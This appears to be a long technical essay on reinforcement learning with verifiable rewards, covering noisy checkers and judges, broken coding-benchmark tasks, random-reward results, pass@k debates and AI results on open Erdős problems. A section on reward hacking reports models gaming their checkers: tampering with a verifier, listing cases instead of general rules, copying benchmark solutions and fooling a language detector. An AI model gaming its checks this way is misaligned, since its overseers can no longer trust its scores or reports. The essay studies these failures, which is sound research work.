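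Model judges are language models that decide whether an answer is right. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) compares a model judge with an answer matcher on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The matcher rejected 10.4% of the right answers and accepted no wrong ones. The judge rejected 16.2% of the right answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones. Judges can also approve text that contains no answer. In another study, a judge based on Llama-3-70B approved such text 80.6% of the time on average, compared with 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. Judges make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of using several. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine frontier judges are worth about two independent votes.

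These are tendencies, and a badly built checker of any type can err in either direction. For example, tests that language models wrote for software repairs were defective and rejected the correct repair 61.9% of the time.

### Three coding tasks in ten

The best-documented recent failure involves the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public problems. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended it as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI considered contaminated. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro in July and withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

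An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, and OpenAI reviewed these in two ways. Investigator agents, with a human making the final judgment, found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Teams of five experienced engineers found 249, or 34.1%. Some tests required details the instructions never mentioned, so correct programs failed, while others covered too little, so incomplete programs passed. The engineers named low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%.

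The best models' pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. But if 27.4% of the tasks are broken, only 72.6% are sound, so a model that passes 80.3% must have passed at least 56 broken ones, or at least 105 on the engineers' count. Some of these may be genuine solutions, since a broken task isn't always impossible. Others may have been copied. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' own records. An independent audit in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable as posed.

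SWE-bench Pro is a test, but training environments for software use the same type of checks. For at least 25% of the tasks sampled from R2E-Gym, a collection of such environments, an automated search found a repair that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

### When most rewards are false

Even a checker with a small error rate can reward mostly wrong answers on hard problems. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and 2% of wrong ones. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, 1,000 attempts produce 10 right answers and 990 wrong ones, and about 20 of the wrong ones pass. About two thirds of the rewarded answers are then wrong. If the model solves a problem half the time, 500 right answers and 10 wrong ones pass, so only about 2% of the rewarded answers are wrong.

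The table shows the share of rewarded answers that are wrong, first for this checker and then for two whose error rates researchers have measured. AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones. The last column uses the judge's error rates on MATH-500.

| Model's true solve rate | Accepts 2% of wrong answers | AceMath-7B-RM | Judge on MATH-500 |
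|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 66% | 77% | 98% |
| 10% | 15% | 23% | 78% |
| 50% | 2% | 3% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 4% |

GRPO makes this worse because it reinforces rare successes most strongly. When a model solves a problem 1% of the time, about 8% of groups of eight answers contain at least one correct answer, but about 21% contain at least one rewarded answer.

The error also makes impossible problems look hard but solvable. A question the model can never solve would seem to have a pass rate of 2%, and a system that selects problems with occasional successes would keep using it. AlphaProof's matchmaker also relies on a mix of successes and failures, but this is safe because Lean checks every success. With other checkers, keeping the pass rate near one half, as many methods of choosing problems try to do, also keeps false passes to a small share of the rewards.

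The table assumes that a checker errs as often on hard problems as on easy ones, which is probably optimistic. One judge that worked without reference answers rejected 49.0% of the right answers in the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% in the easiest. It also got much worse at rejecting wrong answers when a stronger model wrote them.

### Random errors and errors a model can learn

Even so, a model can learn from a checker that is often wrong, as long as its errors are random. A right answer earns the reward with probability 1 − FN and a wrong one with probability FP, where FN and FP are the two error rates. Training learns from the difference between them,

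J = 1 − FP − FN

For the 2% checker, J is 0.98, so on average the signal is only 2% weaker than a perfect checker's. This holds even at a solve rate of 1%, where two thirds of the rewarded answers are wrong. A right answer receives a reward of 1 and a wrong answer receives 0.02 on average. Since the overall average at that solve rate is about 0.03, training still discourages wrong answers. Random false rewards fall on different wrong answers each time, and their effects cancel over many groups.

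Experiments support this up to a point. When researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions (J = 0.2), Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, which the formula doesn't predict. False positives also do more harm than false negatives at the same value of J, so DeepSeek had a good reason to prefer strict rules to learned reward models for R1's reasoning questions.

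The effects don't cancel when a checker always makes the same mistake. Suppose the model gives the right answer 1% of the time, and 2% of the time it gives a type of wrong answer that the checker always accepts. Both earn the same reward each time they appear. The wrong type appears twice as often, so training reinforces it twice as much in total, and its lead over the right answer grows.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues tested the effect of checker errors by planting faults in the checker for simple arithmetic tasks. With one fault that the model could easily trigger, its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when rewards were correct. With another, it levelled off at 64.3%. A third fault gave a reward only half the time, and the model never learned to use it. Consistently rejecting correct answers did less damage. When the checker rejected every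 answer in English, a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at the task. An OLMo model instead learned to fool the program that detected the language.

### Rewards from a coin toss

If the formula is right, a checker with J = 0 should teach the model nothing. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the simplest such checker, which rewards each answer half the time regardless of its content. They used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, and after 300 steps the model's score on MATH-500 had risen by 21.4 percentage points.

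| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The starting model's most common answer | +27.1 |
| An answer known to be wrong | +24.1 |
| A coin toss | +21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | +13.8 |

Part of the explanation is that the model already reasoned in Python code, which it never ran, in about 65% of its answers. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. All of the rewards raised the share of such answers to about 90% or more.

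In the 2026 revision of the paper, Shao and colleagues argue that coin-toss rewards and penalties don't balance out because GRPO limits how far a token's probability can move from its value in the snapshot. Suppose the limit is 20%. A token with a probability of 0.10 reaches it at 0.12. After that, a positive advantage has no further effect, but a negative one still lowers the token's probability. A token with a probability of 0.90 can rise by at most 11%, to 1.00, so it never reaches the upper limit. Random rewards therefore hold rare tokens back more than common ones, and the model does more of what it already tended to do.

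The effect depends on the model. OLMo2-7B improved significantly only with correct rewards, and Llama models generally gained little or got worse. Even with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the gains from the other rewards shrank to between −0.4 and +4.5 points on the 2025 AIME, whose questions were written after the model's training data ended. Correct rewards had a clear advantage on that test.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that the Qwen2.5 model had memorized MATH-500. When they gave it the first 60% of each problem, it reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark released after Qwen2.5, Qwen's reproduction rate fell to zero. They also found that the chat format used in training made the model's starting score artificially low, so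 some of its apparent progress came from adapting to the format.

Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Only correct rewards produced steady improvement on these problems. Random rewards made training unstable, and reversed rewards quickly made the model worse. They conclude that contamination explains the original result.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disagrees. It reports gains from random rewards on models outside the Qwen family too, argues that the bias from GRPO's limit is too small to explain them, and credits the strength of the starting model. It argues that random rewards mainly change how varied the model's outputs are. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) takes the idea further by using random rewards to measure what a model can already do. In its experiments, training an OLMo-2 model on strings of random tokens gave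 sharply different results depending on whether a mathematics instruction came with them.

The cause is still in dispute, but a higher score on an old benchmark doesn't show that the model learned from the checker's verdicts. To show that, researchers need to test the model on problems newer than it is and compare the results with a run that used random rewards. Shao and colleagues now say that large gains on Qwen models can occur without any improvement in capability.

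### Reward hacking in reasoning models

Even checkers made of ordinary code are vulnerable to reward hacking. Helff and colleagues studied logic puzzles in which the model has to find a general rule, but the checker tests only the rule's predictions. On up to 74% of the hard puzzles, one model trained with verifiable rewards listed the answers case by case instead of giving a general rule. In their own training run, the reward kept rising after about step 250 while the true quality of the answers levelled off.

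The damage is greatest when the model can interfere with the checker itself. In one experiment by Wu and Tang, a small model, Phi-4-mini, ended up hacking the checker 99.9% of the time and solving 1.2% of the problems. Its early attempts failed, so it went back to solving problems, but later attempts succeeded. This happened most easily when the model earned few rewards for solving problems honestly, which is another reason to worry about the hardest problems. Judges fail in a similar way. In one run, 94% of a model's outputs ended up as the same stock phrase, which the judge accepted.

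A model can also learn to hack from the examples it is fine-tuned on. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned six models on examples of which only 1.2% contained hacking. Two of the six began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. This matters for recipes like R1's, whose third stage trained on hundreds of thousands of texts that had passed correctness checks. Wrong answers that passed those checks could have entered the training set, though there is no evidence that this happened.

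There is less evidence on the largest models. In Thaman's benchmark of tool-use tasks, 13 frontier models exploited the grading at rates from 0% to 22.3%. The benchmark tested finished models, so it doesn't show whether training on checkable answers taught them to do this. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and few of the models had more than 32 billion parameters.

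### Can the checkers keep up?

The optimistic reply is that a checker is a program, so developers can fix it. OpenAI argues that faults in tests are easier to find now than a short time ago, because its agents can read the code, run the tests and look through failed attempts at a scale that would once have been too expensive. One automated process fixed 9 of 11 faulty coding tasks for only $3.60. Hardening the graders in Thaman's benchmark cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing the share of tasks that the models completed.

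Developers can also correct many false negatives without slowing training much. One method uses a small model to recheck only the answers that the rules reject. This added 2.6 to 2.8 points of accuracy and made each training step only 6% slower. Developers can reduce false positives by filtering the data or repairing the tests. In one set of coding problems, repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the false positives.

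However, a more accurate checker doesn't always produce a much better model. xVerify was far more accurate than a standard matcher but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. Fine-tuning a judge on the inputs that had fooled it cut its false positives during training from an average of 655 to 42. A new search still found inputs that passed 9% to 31% of the time. Egashira and colleagues gave their models a perfect checker on some of the training steps. Using it on one step in ten was enough for models that would have plateaued to improve after a delay, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step, and the models kept producing the rewarded mistakes.

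Training also makes the model better at finding faults in the checker. Helff and colleagues saw more shortcuts with longer training and more reasoning effort. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement for a flawed benchmark, then withdrew its support less than five months later. That episode supports both sides of the argument, since OpenAI's own audit found the problems, but only after the benchmark had become widely used.

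For mathematics, developers can combine imperfect methods with an exact one. JURY-RL, which needs no answer key, takes a model's most common answer and rewards it only if the system can also prove it in Lean. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 over nine benchmarks, against 35.56 when trained with a human answer key, even though the translation into Lean is sometimes wrong. The method works only on questions that a person or program can state in Lean.

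## Does the training create new reasoning or sharpen what the pretrained model has?

In verifiable-reward training, the model draws its attempts from its own policy, which pretraining shaped on human text. If that policy never produces a certain line of reasoning, even an exact checker can't reward it. AlphaZero's search, by contrast, could turn a low-probability move into a training target. Verifiable-reward training may teach models new ways to reason, or it may only make them more reliable at reasoning they could already do occasionally.

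### Giving the base model more attempts

A single-attempt score can't distinguish between these possibilities, so researchers use *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Pass@k is the average of this chance over the test's problems.

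Suppose a base model solves each of two test problems, A and B, 2% of the time. After training, it solves A 80% of the time and never solves B.

| Attempts allowed (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 40% |
| 8 | 15% | 50% |
| 35 | 51% | 50% |
| 256 | 99% | 50% |

With one attempt, the trained model scores 20 times as high as the base model, but with 35 or more attempts the base model scores higher. A different trained model that solved both problems 40% of the time would also have a pass@1 of 40%, but its pass@256 would be almost 100%. The first model's loss of problem B therefore shows up only at the larger k.

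The base model's 99% is hard to use in practice because only about five of its 256 answers to each problem are correct, and a user has to find them. Lean or a good set of unit tests can identify them, but a majority vote would usually miss them. Pass@k therefore measures what a model can produce, which may be much more than a user gets from it.

### Base models that catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k to compare base models with versions trained on checkable answers. For mathematics, they tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six benchmarks, ranging from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, to the 2024 AIME. They sampled 128 answers per problem on the easier benchmarks and up to 1,024 on the AIME and another competition, AMC23. They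 also tested models trained on programming and on problems with images, but most of those started from models already tuned to follow instructions.

The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Two models trained specifically for hard competition problems led by nearly 30 points on the AIME with one attempt, but they also fell behind as the number of attempts grew.

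The lists of solved problems fit this pattern. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once. After reinforcement learning it solved 19, all of them among the original 23. On about fifty programming problems, a tuned model solved 23 before reinforcement learning and 20 after, including one it had previously missed.

Luck could explain some of this. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts on about 64% of the problems. Yue and colleagues therefore read the chains of thought for the hardest problems the models had solved. On the AIME, the base model had at least one sound chain of thought for five of six such problems, leaving out one unclear case, compared with four of six for the trained model. On GSM8K, the base model had one for 24 of 25 problems and the trained model for 23 of 25. The coding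 results followed the same pattern, and a program is unlikely to pass every unit test by luck.

Developers usually put a few worked examples in a base model's prompt to show it the expected format. Yue and colleagues left them out, and the base models still overtook the trained models, even though they often wrote badly formatted or nonsensical answers.

### What happened as training went on

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves to see how pass@k changes during training. They used GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-style problems from the Omni-MATH collection and tested the model on 821 others.

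| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Over the first 150 steps, accuracy on new problems rose by 14.9 points with one attempt and fell by only 0.8 with 256. Over the next 300 steps, it rose by 3.2 points with one attempt and fell by 4.4 with 256. Accuracy on the training problems rose by 16.4 points over the same 300 steps, which suggests that the model was partly memorising them. With the published batch size of 128 questions, 450 steps amount to about 29 passes over the 2,000 problems, whereas R1-Zero made 1.6 passes over its questions. Some of the later loss may therefore come from the small problem set and might not happen in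 a larger run.

The researchers compared six training algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, and found only small differences. On the new problems, pass@256 ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, against 69.1% for the base model. On MATH-500, all six trained models scored 0.2 to 1.2 points higher than the base model. These results are stronger evidence that training adds few solvable problems than that it removes many.

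All six also fell far short of what the base model could already do over many attempts. The base model solved 69.1% of the new problems at least once in 256 attempts, while the best trained model solved 28.1% with one attempt. Sharpening alone could in principle close most of that gap, so a training method that creates no new reasoning could still improve a model a lot.

### Would the base model have written it?

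Solving the same problems doesn't prove that two models reason in the same way, so Yue and colleagues also measured *perplexity*. For a text of T tokens, a model's perplexity is

exp( −(1/T) · Σ log P(token | everything before it) )

Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to the tokens in a text, so a perplexity of 1.25 means an average probability of 0.8. The researchers picked two AIME problems at random, had the base and trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B write 16 answers to each, and computed the base model's perplexity on all the answers. The trained model's answers fell in the lower part of the range for the base model's own, so the base model could easily have written text like them.

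This is weaker evidence than the pass@k results because it rests on only two problems and because an average over a long text hides a rare step. If the base model gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability of 0.9, the text's perplexity is 1.11. If one of those tokens is instead a decisive idea with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the perplexity rises only to 1.12, even though the base model would almost never take that step.

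The study's comparison with distillation is more informative. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to imitate R1's chains of thought clearly beat its base model at every k. A model of that size can therefore learn from a stronger model to solve problems its base model could not.

### What counts as unsolvable

Pass@k can't show that a problem is strictly beyond a model. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any proof. Yue and colleagues accept this but reply that their base models succeeded within a practical number of attempts.

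The same problem affects claims in the other direction. If a model fails all 256 attempts at a problem, its true success rate could still be as high as about 1.2% (the 95% upper bound, which Cai and colleagues calculated). After 1,024 failures, the bound is about 0.3%. A problem labeled "unsolvable" has only gone unsolved within some number of attempts, so a trained model that solves it may have turned a 1 in 500 chance into a reliable skill.

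Most of the models Yue and colleagues studied had between 7 and 32 billion parameters, and all had open weights. In a conference talk, they added a preliminary test of Magistral Medium, a 2025 model from the French company Mistral that they called near the frontier, and reported the same result. They concluded that current training in the open-source community "may not yet deliver" an AlphaGo moment. The test requires the base model, which developers rarely release for frontier systems, so outsiders usually can't run it on the largest models. Results from 2025 also don't set a limit on what much larger training runs can do.

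### Why rare solutions vanish

It is odd that training would make a model unable to solve problems it could solve before, if the checker never rewards a wrong answer. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, offers an explanation based on problems the base model rarely solves, defined as those with a pass rate between about 0.2% and 10%.

A group of eight answers to such a problem often contains no correct one, and GRPO then learns nothing from the group. Meanwhile, training on easier problems keeps changing the model's parameters and makes its answers less varied. The rare solution may disappear before the model has produced it often enough to be rewarded.

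Zhou tested this by changing GRPO for the problems at risk. If the base model failed a problem in all eight trial attempts, training ignored the reward for that problem and only penalised the model for drifting from the base model. Over three training runs on Qwen2.5-7B, this did better than ordinary GRPO both with one attempt and with 256. Zhou points out that the method preserves solutions but does not discover any.

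An experiment by Yue and colleagues fits this account. They raised the trained model's *temperature*, which controls how random its choices are, until its answers were as varied as the base model's. Its pass@k improved a little but stayed below the base model's. Extra randomness doesn't help much once a solution's probability is close to zero.

The same reasoning explains why verifiable-reward training is badly suited to finding an idea like AlphaGo's move 37, which AlphaGo's network gave a probability of 1 in 10,000. R1-Zero wrote about 26 answers to each of its questions, so if it gave a crucial idea that probability, it would have had roughly a 0.3% chance of trying the idea on a given question.

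### Sharper steps and longer problems

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, accept that training mostly sharpens existing skills but argue that this is enough to create new abilities. Suppose a problem takes five steps, and the model gets each one right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, it solves the problem 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). Training that raises its accuracy on each step to 70% increases this to 17% (0.7⁵).

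Whether a problem is out of reach before training depends on how many attempts the model gets. With eight attempts, training raises the chance of at least one success from 2% to 77%, which looks like a new ability. With 1,024 attempts, the same training raises it from 92% to nearly 100%, which looks like sharpening.

Extra attempts help less on longer problems. A model that gets each of 100 steps right 90% of the time solves the whole problem about 3 times in 100,000, so even 1,024 attempts would give it less than a 3% chance of solving it. At 99% per step, it succeeds 37% of the time on a single attempt. In this case, better reliability makes a practically unsolvable problem solvable, and whether that counts as new reasoning mostly depends on the definition.

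To test the idea, Wang and colleagues made up problems in four algebraic systems, presented in unfamiliar forms so that a model could not have memorised the answers. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with GRPO on single operations only, then tested them on problems with two to five operations. The models improved on these too, and their accuracy correlated with the product of their accuracies on the individual steps (0.69 to 0.96). Some skills got worse during training, because the reward is averaged over all problems and a gain on common ones can outweigh a loss on others.

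In these problems, however, the model is told which operations to perform. Many problems are hard because the solver must work out which steps to take. Evidence is mixed on whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to combine its skills.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an expression with a given value. For example, 3, 4 and 6 can make 21 as 6 × 4 − 3. After reinforcement learning, models could solve puzzles with more numbers than those in training, and puzzles whose expressions had structures not seen in training. They learned expressions with evenly sized parts before expressions that form one long chain of operations.

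*OMEGA* (2025) reports less success. Models trained on two mathematical skills separately often scored more than 69% on each, but they usually failed problems that needed both. Their scores stayed near zero on problems that required a new strategy.

Two papers suggest that the answer depends on the model's starting point. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of small problems in finite-field arithmetic. When the fine-tuning examples included a few two-part chains, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. Without them, it brought no improvement, even though the model could solve every part separately. The paper notes a tension with earlier work by Yuan and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), models trained only with reinforcement learning on chains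 of four string operations never reached 3% accuracy. Other models reached 40% to 48% after fine-tuning on combined examples, and reinforcement learning with half the token budget then raised them to 50% to 61%.

A pretrained model has read many worked solutions that combine several techniques, so it may already have seen the kind of examples that the small synthetic experiments had to add. If so, reinforcement learning would have more to build on in some models than in others. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) notes that verifiable-reward training works less well on Llama models than on Qwen models, and links this to what the models learned before that training.

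### Problems the base model never solves

The most direct reply to Yue and colleagues is to start with tasks on which the base model scores zero. Sun, Cao and colleagues (*RL Grokking Recipe*, 2025) built such tasks from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tapes they carry. They invented a programming syntax for the game and wrote new puzzles, so the solutions could not have appeared in any model's pretraining text. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept only tapes that contain a certain sequence of colours.

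Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all 100 test puzzles in this family in 128 attempts at each, which puts its average success rate below about 0.02%. GRPO with an all-or-nothing reward didn't improve the model, because every attempt in each group failed. The researchers then gave partial credit for the share of test cases a program passed. The model improved at first but levelled off after about 100 steps, with almost no complete solutions. When they continued training it with the all-or-nothing reward, it still solved less than 1% of the puzzles for about 450 steps, then its success rate suddenly rose to nearly 100%.

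This is the best evidence that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what its base model could do, because no teacher supplied solutions. Instead, the reward increased as the model got closer to a solution. This makes the training more like that of the early Atari agents, which earned points throughout a game, than like AlphaZero's. It also requires a task where partial success can be measured. A program that passes eight of ten tests may be nearly right, but a wrong answer to an AIME problem doesn't show how close the reasoning came.

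The model learned one strategy for one family of puzzles, and the test puzzles came from the same family as the 742 training puzzles. In further tests, with programs that simulate bouncing balls, trained models handled harder versions of familiar problems and some combinations, but mostly failed when the solution required a different kind of idea.

Sun and colleagues also cite ProRL, a 2025 recipe for much longer reinforcement learning, as evidence for the optimistic side. They say it expanded what models could solve on tasks where the base model did poorly, namely puzzles with letters arranged in two dimensions. This is compatible with the falling pass@256 in Yue and colleagues' run, because their model trained on competition mathematics, which is well represented in pretraining text, and repeated the same 2,000 problems many times. Longer training seems to help most when the task is unfamiliar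 and the supply of problems doesn't run out.

Cai and colleagues, whose curriculum mixes GRPO with worked solutions from a teacher, made the strongest claim of 2026 on ordinary mathematics benchmarks. Their five base models failed a total of 538 problems in 256 attempts. After three rounds of the curriculum, the models could solve 226 of these but could no longer solve 38 others. The teacher wrote only 20 to 43 solutions per round. But the plain GRPO runs used for comparison had neither the teacher nor the curriculum, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

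On average, the plain runs lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points, which agrees with Yue and colleagues, but individual results varied widely. Qwen3-8B rose from 12.2% to 36.7% on the 2025 AIME without any teacher, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 73.6% to 55.4% on MATH-500. Each AIME has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. Some starting scores also look too low. One 8-billion-parameter base model, distilled from a version of R1, solved none of the 2024 AIME problems with single attempts, whereas DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter distilled model scored 72.6%. A limit on answer length may have held the smaller model back, so part of the gain could come from learning to finish within the limit.

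### Is human text a scaffold?

AlphaGo Zero trained without human games and became stronger than the versions that had started from them. Some researchers expect language models to follow the same path. They think reinforcement learning needs pretraining on human text only to get started, and that developers will drop this pretraining once they learn to do without it. If they are right, Yue and colleagues' results reflect an early stage, like AlphaGo before AlphaGo Zero.

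Other game research gives this view some support. The DreamerV3 system learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without the recordings of human players that earlier agents had needed. But its developers rewarded it for each of 12 milestones on the way and made blocks easier to break. As in Sun and colleagues' experiment, a more informative reward replaced human examples.

In StarCraft II, by contrast, AlphaStar relied on human play. *StarCraft II* (2017), the paper that introduced the game as a research environment, predicted that human replays would "bootstrap or complement" reinforcement learning, and AlphaStar used them for both. According to *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021), a survey, its agents first learned from 971,000 replays by players in the top 22%, then from a smaller set by much stronger players. During reinforcement learning, the developers penalised agents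 for drifting from human play and gave each one a list of the first 20 buildings and units from a human opening. There is little fighting early in a StarCraft game, so an agent gets hardly any feedback on its opening.

AlphaStar used human data throughout its method but still surpassed the people it imitated. It is also closer to today's language models than AlphaZero is, because it started from imitation and, as *AI and Wargaming* (2020) notes, used no search-based planning.

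Human data was dispensable in Go but not in StarCraft II, even though both games have exact rules and a clear winner. One likely reason is the number of correct actions a learner must take before a good idea brings any advantage. In Go, a beginner who captures a few stones by accident is already better off, while a plan in StarCraft may need thousands of correct actions to help. Long chains of reasoning look more like StarCraft in this respect.

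A short program can state the rules of Go in full, but what English words mean depends on how people use them, and the main record of that is human text. One 2024 AIME problem asks how many of the 900 residents of Aimeville own all four of a diamond ring, a set of golf clubs, a garden spade and a bag of candy hearts. The answer is 73, but a system that had never read English would have no way to learn what the question means from a reward for producing that number.

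Yue and colleagues also argue that the pretrained policy both makes learning possible and confines it. Text that departs far from what the model has read is nearly always nonsense and earns no reward, so training pulls the model back towards familiar reasoning. Their argument about size is weaker. They estimate about 10^768 possibilities in Go and about 10^10,000 in language, but size alone isn't decisive, because nobody can enumerate Go either.

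AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, but *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) argues that it still relied on human knowledge. People gave it the rules and a representation suited to the game, and they designed its tree search, which it did not learn from data. A language model trained without human text would still need people to supply something equivalent to the rules, and for most subjects no one has written such rules down.

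The scaffold argument is therefore most plausible for formal mathematics and some kinds of programming. Lean's kernel determines what counts as a proof without reference to English, and a system can generate its own statements to prove, as Minimo does on a small scale. Even in formal mathematics, developers are still some way from training without human proofs, since AlphaProof kept learning from them throughout its main training run.

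## Have reasoning models found anything that humans had not?

Unsolved problems can test whether a model goes beyond what people have written. To match AlphaGo's move 37, a reasoning model's result would have to be new, verified as correct, and beyond the reach of a system that only imitates experts.

The last condition is the hardest to establish, because a theorem can be new and still follow from a routine use of a published method. In 2026 the mathematician Peter Sarnak proposed a strict test, which *From Solvers to Research* (2026) calls the "AlphaZero Test". A theorem prover would have to decide the Ramanujan conjecture, which Pierre Deligne proved in the 1970s, from its elementary statement, without outside data or theory. This would test independence from human knowledge, not novelty. The systems that solved open problems in 2026 had all been trained on a great deal of human mathematics.

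### AlphaZero's descendants

DeepMind applied AlphaZero's method to an open problem as early as 2022 with AlphaTensor, which looked for ways to multiply two matrices (grids of numbers) with fewer multiplications. The usual method needs 8 for 2×2 matrices. Volker Strassen found one with 7 in 1969, and using it twice gives 49 for 4×4 matrices. AlphaTensor treats the search as a one-player game. The position is a three-dimensional table of numbers that represents the problem, and each move subtracts a simple table that stands for one multiplication. The game ends when only zeros remain. The player loses a point for each move, so the highest-scoring game gives the method with the fewest multiplications.

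AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications, though it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. It also beat the best known methods for ordinary numbers for some other matrix sizes. Anyone can check these results by multiplying them out. Within days, the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer turned AlphaTensor's 96-multiplication method for 5×5 matrices into one with 95. In 2023, DeepMind's AlphaDev built sorting programs one machine instruction at a time and found a routine for three numbers with 17 instructions instead of 18. These discoveries are the same kind as AlphaZero's, but each system could play only the narrow game its developers had designed.

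Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) uses language models instead. Gemini models propose changes to a program, an evaluator runs and scores it, and the best versions go into the prompts for the next round. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time. The scores guided the search but did not update the models' parameters. Training on verifiable rewards therefore contributed at most indirectly, through whatever it had added to Gemini beforehand.

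### Sixty-eight open problems on a fixed budget

AlphaEvolve works only on problems whose solution is an object that a program can score. But most open problems require a proof of a general statement, and in 2026 reasoning models began to produce such proofs. In May, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Such announcements are hard to interpret. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), based on a lecture by Terence Tao, points out that developers announce successes but not failures, and often leave out the number of attempts, the cost and the amount of human help.

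Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, set up a test that avoids most of these problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open in August 2026. He required that a human solution to each would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The model has one attempt, $300 and 72 hours to prove each conjecture or its negation in Lean. It has no human guidance or internet access, but can consult 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. A separate checker confirms that the model proved exactly the right statement, then replays the proof through Lean's kernel.

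GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the four other models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, solved none. The cost was roughly $10,000 per solution. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets, and its total rose to five. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000.

| Problem | Question | Answer | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
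|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If every subset of n whole numbers has a different sum, must the largest number be at least a fixed fraction of 2ⁿ? | No | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Can a graph that needs infinitely many colours be arbitrarily close to needing only two in every finite part? | No | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Does the number of primes dividing the pairwise sums of n numbers grow faster than log n? | Yes | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
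| 548 | Must a graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges contain every tree with k points? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Can the number of edges that forces a two-colourable pattern grow like n to any fractional power from 1 up to 2? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $617 |

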